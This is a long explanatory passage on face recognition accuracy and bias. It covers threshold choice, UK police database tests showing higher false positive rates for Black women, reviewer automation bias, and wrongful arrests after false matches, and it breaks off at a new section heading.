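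The formula counts photographs, so a person whom police have arrested five times may be in the gallery five times. If one group has more photographs per person than another, its members have more chances of a false match, even if the groups have the same number of people. The increase is probably less than proportional, because a stranger who does not resemble someone in one photograph is unlikely to match the others. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) finds that imbalance in the number of people and imbalance in the number of images per person have different effects on a model's performance for men and women. It concludes that audits must control for these effects.

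The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. This fits the prediction, but there are too few cases to tell how much of the pattern comes from the galleries, from higher FMRs, or from police decisions. Howard and colleagues tested volunteers, not a police database, and called for audits of systems in use to find out whether the effect they measured leads to unequal outcomes.

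### Where the prediction fails

Neither the single-group formula nor the matrix predicts the false positives of software that normalises scores or otherwise departs from N separate comparisons. NIST points out that the studies by Howard's and Drozdowski's teams do not mention this exception.

Score normalisation could reduce the effect of an uneven gallery, because adding more people from one group would no longer increase false positives in proportion. But the 2019 searches in which NIST could not detect a differential used galleries with equal numbers from each group, so they don't show whether the same algorithms would do as well on a gallery that is 90% men. Normalisation might work less well for a group with few photographs in the gallery.

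IDSL recommends that buyers use NIST's results to draw up a shortlist, then test the candidates with probes and galleries that match the size and demographics of the intended use. A buyer can check whether the matrix applies by adapting the two-gallery test for the effect of size, using galleries of equal size but different make-up. If women's FPIR rises roughly in line with the number of women enrolled, the buyer can use the matrix to predict how other galleries would affect FPIR. If it barely changes, the buyer will have to measure each group's FPIR directly, and do so again when the make-up of the gallery changes substantially.

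## Threshold choice: the same algorithm at two settings

Once the model and the gallery are fixed, an operator controls errors mainly through the threshold. Two photographs of one person usually score higher than photographs of two strangers, but in most systems the two ranges overlap. With a threshold inside the overlap, the system accepts some pairs of strangers and rejects some genuine pairs. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

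The best threshold depends on how many strangers the software compares with each probe. The table shows the invented model's results at three thresholds in the two earlier deployments. The passport gate and the camera with a 10,000-person watchlist each check a million people, including 100 impostors at the gate and 100 listed people at the camera. The miss rates of 0.5% and 5% are assumptions.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
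|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Miss rate | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Gate: genuine travellers refused | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Gate: impostors admitted | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Camera: listed people flagged | 99 or 100 | 99 | 95 |
| Camera: unlisted people flagged | 632,000 | 9,950 | 100 |
| Camera: share of alerts that are right | 0.02% | 1% | 49% |

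The strict threshold is a poor choice at the gate because it turns away 40,000 more genuine travellers than the middle one and stops, on average, only 0.0001 more impostors. Even the loose threshold would be adequate if impostors carried random passports. But if they chose passports well enough to raise the FMR 460-fold, as in the worst case from NIST's 2019 study, the loose threshold would admit about five of the 100 impostors and the middle one about 0.05, which is a good reason to choose the middle one.

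At the camera, moving from the middle threshold to the strict one misses four more listed people but flags 9,850 fewer unlisted ones. This raises the share of correct alerts from one in a hundred to about half. A threshold that suits the gate would overwhelm the camera's operators with false alerts, because the gate makes one comparison per person and the camera makes 10,000.

The strict threshold keeps false matches rare only in a gallery of this size. In a gallery of 12 million, about 11% of searches for people who are not enrolled would still return a false match.

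### Searches without a threshold

With the threshold at zero, as in investigative searches, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% for every group, so a difference between groups can appear only in the human review. If the algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, an officer searching for a member of that group gets closer lookalikes with higher scores and has to reject them by eye.

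A test can easily leave out the effect of the threshold. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), written for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, evaluated the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The forces apply no threshold when they search with still photographs. In the test, which used a gallery of about 178,000 custody photographs, every search for an enrolled person ranked that person first. The police's summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), therefore reported no demographic variation for these searches.

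That is true of finding people who are in the gallery, but Mansfield's figures do show a difference in searches for people who are not. Photographs of 17 volunteers scored 0.56 or more against a stranger in the gallery. Eleven of the 17 were Black, four were Asian and two were white, although white volunteers supplied 46% of the searches and Black volunteers 26%. An officer reviewing a search for a Black suspect who is not in the gallery is therefore more likely to face a convincing wrong candidate.

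Operators can also shorten the candidate list. The test returned up to 200 candidates per search, and Mansfield suggested that 10 might be enough. When the wanted person isn't enrolled, that cuts the number of innocent people under review from 200 to 10. A shorter list may miss the right face more often when images are blurred, because the face can sit further down the list. The test did not include such images.

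### The test of the Police National Database

The most revealing British case concerns the Police National Database, an intelligence system that all UK forces share. The government built it after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002, when an inquiry recommended a national view of local police records. According to the official *Summary* (2025) of the test, forces have been able to search it by face since 2013. They run about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, using software from the company Cognitec. (POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, gives a lower figure of over 16.5 million facial records.)

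*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports the results of a test of the software that the Home Office commissioned in winter 2023. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from Mansfield's study. The volunteers were aged 12 to 76 and were recruited from agencies for film extras and from the police cadets. Some photographs were posed like custody photographs, and others were selfies or snapshots taken with phones and cameras, indoors and out.

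The laboratory also added a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and white). It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. With a threshold, the results depended heavily on the setting:

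| Threshold | Enrolled people missed | FPIR, all | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

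At a threshold of 0.80, searches for unenrolled white women returned a stranger 0.1% of the time. This rate, the FPIR, was about 100 times as high for Black women but only 0.4% for Black men. It was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

Whether lowering the threshold makes the software less fair depends on the measure. When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of the rate for Black people to the rate for white people falls from more than 100 to about 4, but the gap between the two rates grows from 5 percentage points to 39. Black people in the gallery are still much worse off at 0.70, because most of the strangers returned in searches for Black people are also Black.

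At 0.90 the software produced no false positives, but it missed 2% of enrolled Asian volunteers, 9% of white ones and 13% of Black ones. The miss rate was highest for Black men, at 17%, although they had few false positives at 0.80.

The test was too small to measure rare errors precisely. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the margin of error on their 9.9% false positive rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The 0.04% rate for white volunteers has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as it would if one volunteer had produced a single false positive. The rate was almost certainly higher for Black women, since chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand. But "100 times" is a rough figure.

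### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

The real database is about 105 times the size of the test gallery. If Cognitec's false positives grow as the plain formula predicts, an FPIR of 2.7% in the test would become 94% in the real database at the same threshold. Police figures suggest that the actual rate is lower. Before forces changed the threshold in 2024, 56% of searches produced a possible match, including correct ones. Police images are often worse than the volunteers' snapshots, so they may score lower against everybody. False matches may also cluster on a few faces, or the software may adjust its scores to the gallery.

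The make-up of the real database differs as well. The test gallery gave each group equal space, and the laboratory warned that both the gallery and the people searched for affect who gets wrongly returned. In a retrospective search, the person at risk is the stranger in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated who those strangers would be if the people searched for matched recent arrests in England and Wales, while the gallery stayed balanced:

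| Group | Share of people searched for | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. Even so, Black women make up 1% of the searches here but 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

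A threshold reduces every group's exposure to false matches but widens the relative gap between groups. If police searched for equal numbers of people from all six groups, 100 non-mated searches without a threshold would put about 20 Black women and 13 white men at the top of the candidate lists. At a threshold of 0.70, only 34 of those searches would return anyone, and the top candidates would include about 13 Black women and one white man.

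### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, and its ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs had learned of it in September. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, made public what the chiefs did next.

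The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered the threshold raised to a level where the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council went back to the old threshold a month later.

According to internal documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now "of limited benefit". The council's lead for the database later told DESIblitz in a statement that the reversal "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The council reissued its training and guidance and relied on the rule that a trained user and an investigating officer must both examine any match and look for other evidence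 before acting.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He questioned whether the tool was only useful if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He also said that wrong matches take up police time.

The dispute depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which neither side has published. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine in ten false positives and lost only 1.6% of the genuine matches. If police images gave similar results, nearly all of the leads the forces complained of losing would have pointed to the wrong person.

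But police images are often frames from CCTV or doorbell cameras, and a poor image of the right person can easily score below a threshold that a good one clears. Some of the lost leads were surely real. The forces could have settled the matter by comparing the number of confirmed identifications in the month with the higher threshold with the numbers in the months before it. The police had a strong case for going back to the lower threshold if confirmed identifications fell by three quarters, but almost none if they hardly fell.

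Outsiders can't check the current setting, because the Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it was. The official summary says that at the operational setting the software would find an enrolled person in over 99% of searches. That rules out 0.85, where the laboratory measured 97.4%, and suggests a setting of 0.80 or lower. At 0.80 the FPIR for Black volunteers was 5.5%, and at 0.70 it was 51%, so the possible harm varies widely depending on the undisclosed setting.

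The summary describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, spoke of "a concerning in-built bias". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in the week before the laboratory's report came out in December 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

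The government has bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia as part of a £26 million national facial recognition system. In March 2026 the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that police would test it "in the coming months" and then decide on a wider rollout. In the same answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), she said that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, and that the Home Office gives no guidance on it.

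The old algorithm was apparently still in use eight months later. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### The NEC, Corsight and Idemia tests

Mansfield's study also tested NEC's software on live video. Volunteers walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, and the laboratory later ran the recordings against the gallery of 178,000. At a threshold of 0.64, the system produced no false positives and recognised 79% of the enrolled volunteers who passed. At 0.56, it recognised 94%, but the FPIR was 1.15%. At that setting, 22 Black volunteers had a false positive, compared with eight Asian and three white volunteers. Mansfield advised forces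 to use 0.60 or higher where they could.

At a threshold of 0.60, the software's default, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance, but only seven volunteers had a false positive. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks past the cameras. If every walk had carried the same risk, all seven would have been non-white about 1.5% of the time. That calculation was made after seeing the result, which exaggerates how surprising the result is, so it does not prove a difference. But with only seven cases, the lack of statistical significance is also weak evidence that the risk was equal.

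Raising the threshold makes differences between groups harder to detect because it leaves fewer errors to compare. In the Cognitec test at 0.85, the FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white volunteers, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to assess. A system can therefore appear fair in a small test at a high threshold partly because there are too few errors to reveal a difference.

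Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the deployment. Mansfield scaled the live results down in proportion to watchlist size, as the N × FMR formula allows when the FPIR is small. At a threshold of 0.60, an FPIR of 0.30% against 178,000 photographs becomes 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000 passers-by, against a list of 10,000. For the lists of about 16,800 that the Metropolitan Police used in January 2026, the same scaling gives about 1 in 3,500. The force's reported rate, one false alert per 300,000 faces, is about 85 times lower, which suggests that the force now uses a stricter threshold than 0.60.

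The laboratory tested a second live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000. Science & Technology in Policing's summary, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, reports no significant differences between groups at 55 or 63 and gives no result for 50. The same caution about small numbers applies. A force may also find problems of its own. Essex Police did, and paused its live deployments over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

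Idemia's algorithm did best. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the volunteers and gallery from the Cognitec test. The highest score between two strangers was 3051 and the lowest genuine score was 3981, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group. At a threshold of 1000, every non-mated search returned somebody scoring above it, so the FPIR was 100%.

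Below 3052 a differential appears, but a much smaller one than Cognitec's. The fairest comparison sets each algorithm to make about the same number of false positives overall:

| FPIR | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

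Idemia's algorithm spreads its false positives far more evenly, and the remaining differences at a threshold of 2212 were not significant. At a very high threshold of 7727, it failed to return 10% of enrolled Black women and 5% of enrolled Black men, but nobody would need to set it that high for photographs like these.

The perfect range might not hold in the real database. Finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true FPIR of up to about 0.08%, using the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. With a gallery 105 times larger, that limit rises to about 8% under the plain formula. The true limit is higher still because the searches come from only 401 people. The genuine scores were also optimistic, since the volunteers' photographs came from one or two days, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. Older photographs would lower genuine scores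 and a larger gallery would raise the highest scores from strangers, so the gap between them would shrink.

### Stricter thresholds, separate thresholds or a new algorithm

The most cautious remedy is to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives and apply it to everyone. With Cognitec, a force that wanted no group's FPIR much above 1% in the test would choose 0.85. Every other group would then get fewer false positives than the target allows, and the force would miss 2.6% of enrolled people instead of 1%. A force that wanted no false positives at all in the test would choose 0.90, and would miss 8% of enrolled people overall and 17% of enrolled Black men.

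Missed matches can also do harm, because police use these searches to identify missing or dead people, and a miss can leave a family without an answer. Still, raising the threshold takes effect immediately and costs nothing, so it is the natural stopgap while a force waits for better software.

Separate thresholds would reduce one group's false positives without raising the threshold for everyone. In the Cognitec test, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at a common threshold of 0.80 is 0.1% for white women and 9.9% for Black women. If the police searched for white women at 0.75 and Black women at 0.85, the rates would be 3.2% and 1.2%, and the software would miss 1.1% of enrolled white women and 2% of enrolled Black women. The two false positive rates would be much closer, though white women would have more false positives than at 0.80.

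Setting separate thresholds for demographic groups suits verification better than identification. A passport states its holder's sex, age and nationality, so a border gate could look up a threshold without guessing anything from the face. A search starts with an unknown person, often in a poor image, and someone or some program would first have to judge that person's ethnicity. A wrong judgement would lead to the wrong threshold, and people of mixed ethnicity would have no obvious one. Police would also be treating equal scores differently because of race, which invites a legal challenge even when the purpose is to equalise errors.

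An operator can set separate thresholds to equalise either false matches or misses between groups, but rarely both. In the earlier invented example, a higher threshold for group B equalised the false matches but left group B with twice group A's miss rate.

Of the three options, only changing the algorithm improves the trade-off between false positives and missed matches. At the same overall number of false positives, Idemia's algorithm cut the FPIR for Black women from 9.9% to 3.8% and found every enrolled volunteer. Part of the gain may have been available years earlier, because the Cognitec version that police used was out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had since moved from its B12 algorithm to B16 and completely replaced the component that finds faces. The laboratory did not test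 the newer version, so it is unknown how much an upgrade would have helped.

A new algorithm needs its own threshold, because the old setting of 0.80 can't be carried over to a scale that runs past 18,000. The police could choose one properly during their trial of Idemia's software by searching the full database with CCTV images of people known to be absent from it, and counting the false positives for each group at every threshold under consideration. The chief constable who sets the threshold could then see how many confirmed identifications would be lost with each increase, a figure that was missing from the argument in 2024.

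## What happens after a false match

Even a carefully chosen threshold lets some false matches through. Nobody reviews a false match at a passport gate afterward, but one in a police search may start an investigation.

### Who loses, and who finds out

In verification, a false match gives an impostor whatever the real person was entitled to. Someone who passes a bank's face check as a customer can take that customer's money. At a border gate or a pharmacy, the system's owner bears most of the loss.

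The system's records don't distinguish a false match from a genuine one. The account holder usually finds out from the consequences, such as a missing payment, but a traveller may never hear that someone used their stolen passport to get through a gate. Once the account holder reports the problem, the log helps because it shows which identity the impostor claimed and when. The bank can freeze the account and ask for a PIN as well as a face in future, but the account holder may still have to persuade the bank that somebody else passed the check.

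If officers stop a man in the street after a false match, he finds out at once and can show identification. If the match came from a detective's search of custody photographs, he finds out only if the police contact him, and even then he may not learn that software suggested his name. (Searches that grant access are different. As in NIST's boarding example, a false match there helps the stowaway and harms the airline.)

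The mistake is also harder to correct. Someone wrongly matched to a watchlist cannot ask to be removed, because the photograph on the list is of somebody else. His face will score about as high against that photograph at the next camera that uses the same list and algorithm. The operator could record that they are different people, but would probably need to keep a photograph of the innocent person to do so.

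### Shoppers on the wrong end of a watchlist

SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes a mistake involving a retail watchlist at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London. Staff looked from a phone to Warren Rajah's face and back, took his shopping and told him to leave. Sainsbury's and Facewatch, the system's supplier, both said that the alert had concerned another person and that staff had approached the wrong man. After this one-to-many mistake, Rajah had to offer himself for a one-to-one check, sending Facewatch his passport and a headshot to establish that he was not on any list.

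In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit. Facewatch again blamed human error. If somebody had put Long on the list by mistake, a match would have identified him correctly even though the accusation was false. False match rates do not count such cases, and a more accurate algorithm would only flag him more reliably.

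In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting, and that the system had produced thousands of false matches. It said staff had followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, and in one case had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

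In its complaint, the FTC mainly blamed how Rite Aid ran the system. It said the company had not tested the system's accuracy, had enrolled blurry photographs, and had barely trained staff to expect false matches. Some alerts matched customers to people enrolled thousands of miles away, which staff could have recognised as implausible before approaching the customer. The FTC also said that false matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops, but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. If it uses such a system after that, it must tell people when it enrols them and respond to their complaints in writing. Most people wrongly matched in its shops could not have complained about the system because they did not know it existed.

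### Human review at the gate and at the screen

Police forces often answer concerns about false matches by pointing out that a person checks every result. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, quotes guidance from US police chiefs that calls this review "arguably the most important" step. If reviewers caught nearly all false matches, a search would be little more dangerous to bystanders than a passport check.

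Review works differently in the two modes. At a passport gate, nobody reviews a false match, because the gate has already opened. Officers at a desk see only the travellers the gate refuses. In the earlier example of a million travellers, those are 9,999 genuine travellers and essentially all 100 impostors.

Officers are far more likely than the software to accept an impostor. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport-issuing officers to compare photographs with the people presenting them in person. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and on a standard test they did no better than the general public. If officers accepted 14 of the 100 impostors, compared with 0.0001 for the software alone, they would have let in almost every impostor who entered the country. The 14% is probably too high for impostors who carry a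 random stranger's passport, and real officers also ask questions and inspect the document, but the gap is so wide that human review is still clearly the weaker part of this system.

In a police search, by contrast, reviewers see the matches and can reject a false one. Researchers have run many experiments since 2015 on how often they do so.

### Choosing from a candidate list

The most realistic of the older experiments comes from the Australian Passport Office, which searches its database for each applicant's face to catch people applying under a second name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used real application photographs and the office's own search software, made by Cognitec. For each applicant, the software returned the eight closest faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the trials, the researchers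 replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

In a first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants, 41% of adolescents and 39% of children. The second compared three groups, with 18 seconds allowed for each list:

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
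|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

A participant who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, better than the average passport officer, but would have missed every fraudster. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, and experienced officers did no better than new ones.

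The examiners missed the applicant's photograph about as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong face less often. In police work, picking the wrong face is the error that incriminates an innocent person. There were only seven examiners, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of their training from natural ability. White and colleagues recommended choosing reviewers by testing them, which costs little. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* later used the same task to study which staff should do the work.

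Examiners on a real case have far more than the test's 18 seconds, which should help them. But only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, according to an estimate that White and colleagues cite, and people find mismatches harder to spot when they are rare. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a study of one-to-one comparisons, software helped people spot these rare mismatches but also biased them.

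### Why the closest face in a million is hard to reject

White and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people made errors on 30% of line-ups of ten faces. People had chosen those faces from much smaller collections. The passport photographs were also taken years apart, rather than minutes apart as in the earlier experiment, which makes the right person harder to recognise. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant, because those lists had no old photograph to recognise. White and colleagues attribute these errors to the size of the database.

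Suppose a reviewer would mistake one random stranger in 10,000 for the person in the probe. Given one random stranger's photograph, he would almost always be right. In a gallery of 12 million, however, he would mistake about 1,200 people for that person. If the software ranked faces by the same resemblance he sees, those 1,200 would be at the top of the list, and he could not tell any of the first eight candidates from the person in the probe. If it ranked them by something unrelated to what he sees, the first eight would include on average 0.0008 such people. Real software falls somewhere in between, because people and algorithms rely on some of the same features.

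A reviewer, like the software, has a false match rate of his own, and the search multiplies it.

White and colleagues found possible evidence of the effect in their data. Participants were right on 52.3% of lists for non-white applicants and 48.1% for white ones, the opposite of what most studies of mainly white participants find. The researchers, who made this comparison after the fact, suggested a possible explanation. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces from which to pick a convincing stranger.

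*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) concludes that reviewers' success in catching false matches depends on the algorithm and how strict its threshold is. A strict threshold removes the easy errors first, so a police force that raises its threshold should expect fewer false matches, but ones that are harder for reviewers to catch.

### What a displayed result does to judgement

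Reviewers usually know that the software has already paired the two faces they are comparing. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how that knowledge affected 343 volunteers, after excluding 33 who failed a check with celebrity faces.

Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale, from certain that the pair showed different people to certain that it showed the same person. A control group saw only the photographs. The others saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people". One group believed the labels came from a computer, and another believed they came from a human. The labels carried no information, because half of these volunteers saw each pair with one label and half saw it with the other.

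| Label shown | Strangers judged to be the same person | Genuine pairs judged to be the same person | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 3.7 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 3.9 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 2.9 |

The last column divides the third by the second and shows how much weight to give a reviewer's "yes". Howard and colleagues found no sign that the labels distracted people from the faces, which was earlier researchers' explanation. Volunteers could tell the pairs apart about as well as before, but they were willing to say "same" at a lower level of resemblance, much as a system does when an operator lowers its threshold.

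A likelihood ratio of 2.9 is weak evidence. In the earlier example, the man the police found by searching a million photographs had a 10% chance of being the robber. If a reviewer like these volunteers agrees with the software, the chance rises to 24%. At the street camera, where 99% of alerts were wrong, such reviewers would accept about 2,500 of the 9,950 false alerts and 71 of the 99 correct ones, so about 97% of the people stopped would still be wrongly matched. Trained examiners would do better than members of the public, and the genuine pairs in the experiment were chosen to be hard, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for any police force.

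A second reviewer adds less protection than independent review would, because both reviewers look at the same lookalike and the second usually knows that the first has confirmed the match. If two people each wrongly accepted a quarter of false matches independently, only 6% would get past both. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted computers', yet a label from a human swayed them as much as one from a computer.

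Investigators often see other information about a candidate besides a label. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with candidates who were all innocent. Each candidate was randomly assigned a similarity score in one task and a piece of background information, such as an allegation of similar crimes in the past, in another. Participants thought that candidates with high scores or incriminating histories looked more like the perpetrator, and their choices followed this randomly assigned information, which is evidence of bias. In the first task 74% of participants identified somebody, and in the second 57% did, but those percentages don't measure the bias, since some people would have picked a face without any extra information.

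An officer beside a street camera has seconds to judge a match, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely on the software more when hurried. It also describes an experiment in which people tended to follow an invented algorithm that was wrong 20% of the time, even after the researchers told them to ignore it.

One argument for showing people the software's result is that, in the same literature, people were more accurate with a real algorithm's help than alone, because the algorithm was usually right. Howard and colleagues suggest that an examiner could reach a decision without seeing the algorithm's, and a third person could then combine the two. Candidate lists make this difficult, because a face is on the list only if the software put it there. How a screen should present these lists is an open question. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues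 (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, studied it with the Italian police's system, varying the layout and whether operators saw a percentage beside each face.

### From a search result to an arrest

Detroit police suspected Robert Williams of stealing watches from a shop after a face recognition search with a still from the shop's video returned his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had watched the video, but had not witnessed the theft, then picked him out of six photographs. In January 2020, police phoned Williams at work and told him to come in to be arrested. He thought it was a prank. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* recounts that officers handcuffed him about an hour later on his front lawn, in front of his wife and daughters.

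The police held Williams for about 30 hours and took his photograph, fingerprints and DNA. A false match can therefore add an innocent person's photograph to the gallery, where every later search compares it with a new suspect's unless somebody deletes it. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests based only on a face search or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

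The second part of that agreement matters because a line-up looks like independent evidence. Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in 2023 after a face search and after the victim picked her from a line-up. In August 2024, Florida police arrested a Fort Myers man over an attempt to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, about 300 miles away. Local news reported that the software had rated him a 93% match and that two witnesses had then picked out his photograph. Prosecutors dropped that case too. A detective who reads such a score as a 93% chance of guilt has little reason to check where the man was that day.

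A detective fills most of a photo lineup with people who broadly fit the description, but the suspect's photo is there because it ranked first in a search of a gallery that may hold millions. A witness may well pick it even if it shows an innocent man, as in the earlier example of the robber's lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) examines this step, and its references include a lawsuit that a Florida man brought in 2026 over a wrongful arrest after a false match.

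The best-known British case is that of Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that works against knife crime. In February 2024 a live camera near London Bridge station wrongly matched him to someone on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist. By his account, officers asked for his fingerprints, threatened him with arrest, and let him go only after he showed them a copy of his passport. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued in the High Court that the force's policy was unlawful because it left officers too much choice about where to put cameras and whom to look for. The force won in 2026, but the court was judging the policy, so the ruling does not mean that the alert on Thompson was correct or that he had any quick way to disprove it.

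### The November 2026 inspection

After the bias in the Police National Database became public, the Home Office asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to look at retrospective searches and whether the bias had affected anybody. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government said a match is "only ever one piece of intelligence" in a wider investigation.

HMICFRS published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) on 11 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, it found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" or that they needed to make further enquiries before taking enforcement action. Others did not always do enough to corroborate a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

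The inspectors also found users who searched with blurred images or with pictures containing several faces. Such a search is less likely to return the right person but still returns other people. Reviewers have little guidance on poor images. *Peepers & Pixels* found that no earlier study had clearly defined the resolution below which human judgement of a face becomes unreliable. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them could still be falsely matched.

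Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police were committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Pete Fussey, the former adviser who had criticised the return to the lower threshold, said the report gave examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without question, although the law requires meaningful human scrutiny.

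The police rule that officers must look for other evidence before acting is a good one, because evidence unrelated to a suspect's face can catch an error made by both the software and the people reviewing the photograph. But the rule protects people only if officers know it and follow it, and the inspection shows that some did not, although HMICFRS described the serious failures as few. In August, the Information Commissioner's Office had warned that a false match can lead to wrongful intervention, accusation or arrest, and had found compliance weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

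### What nobody counts

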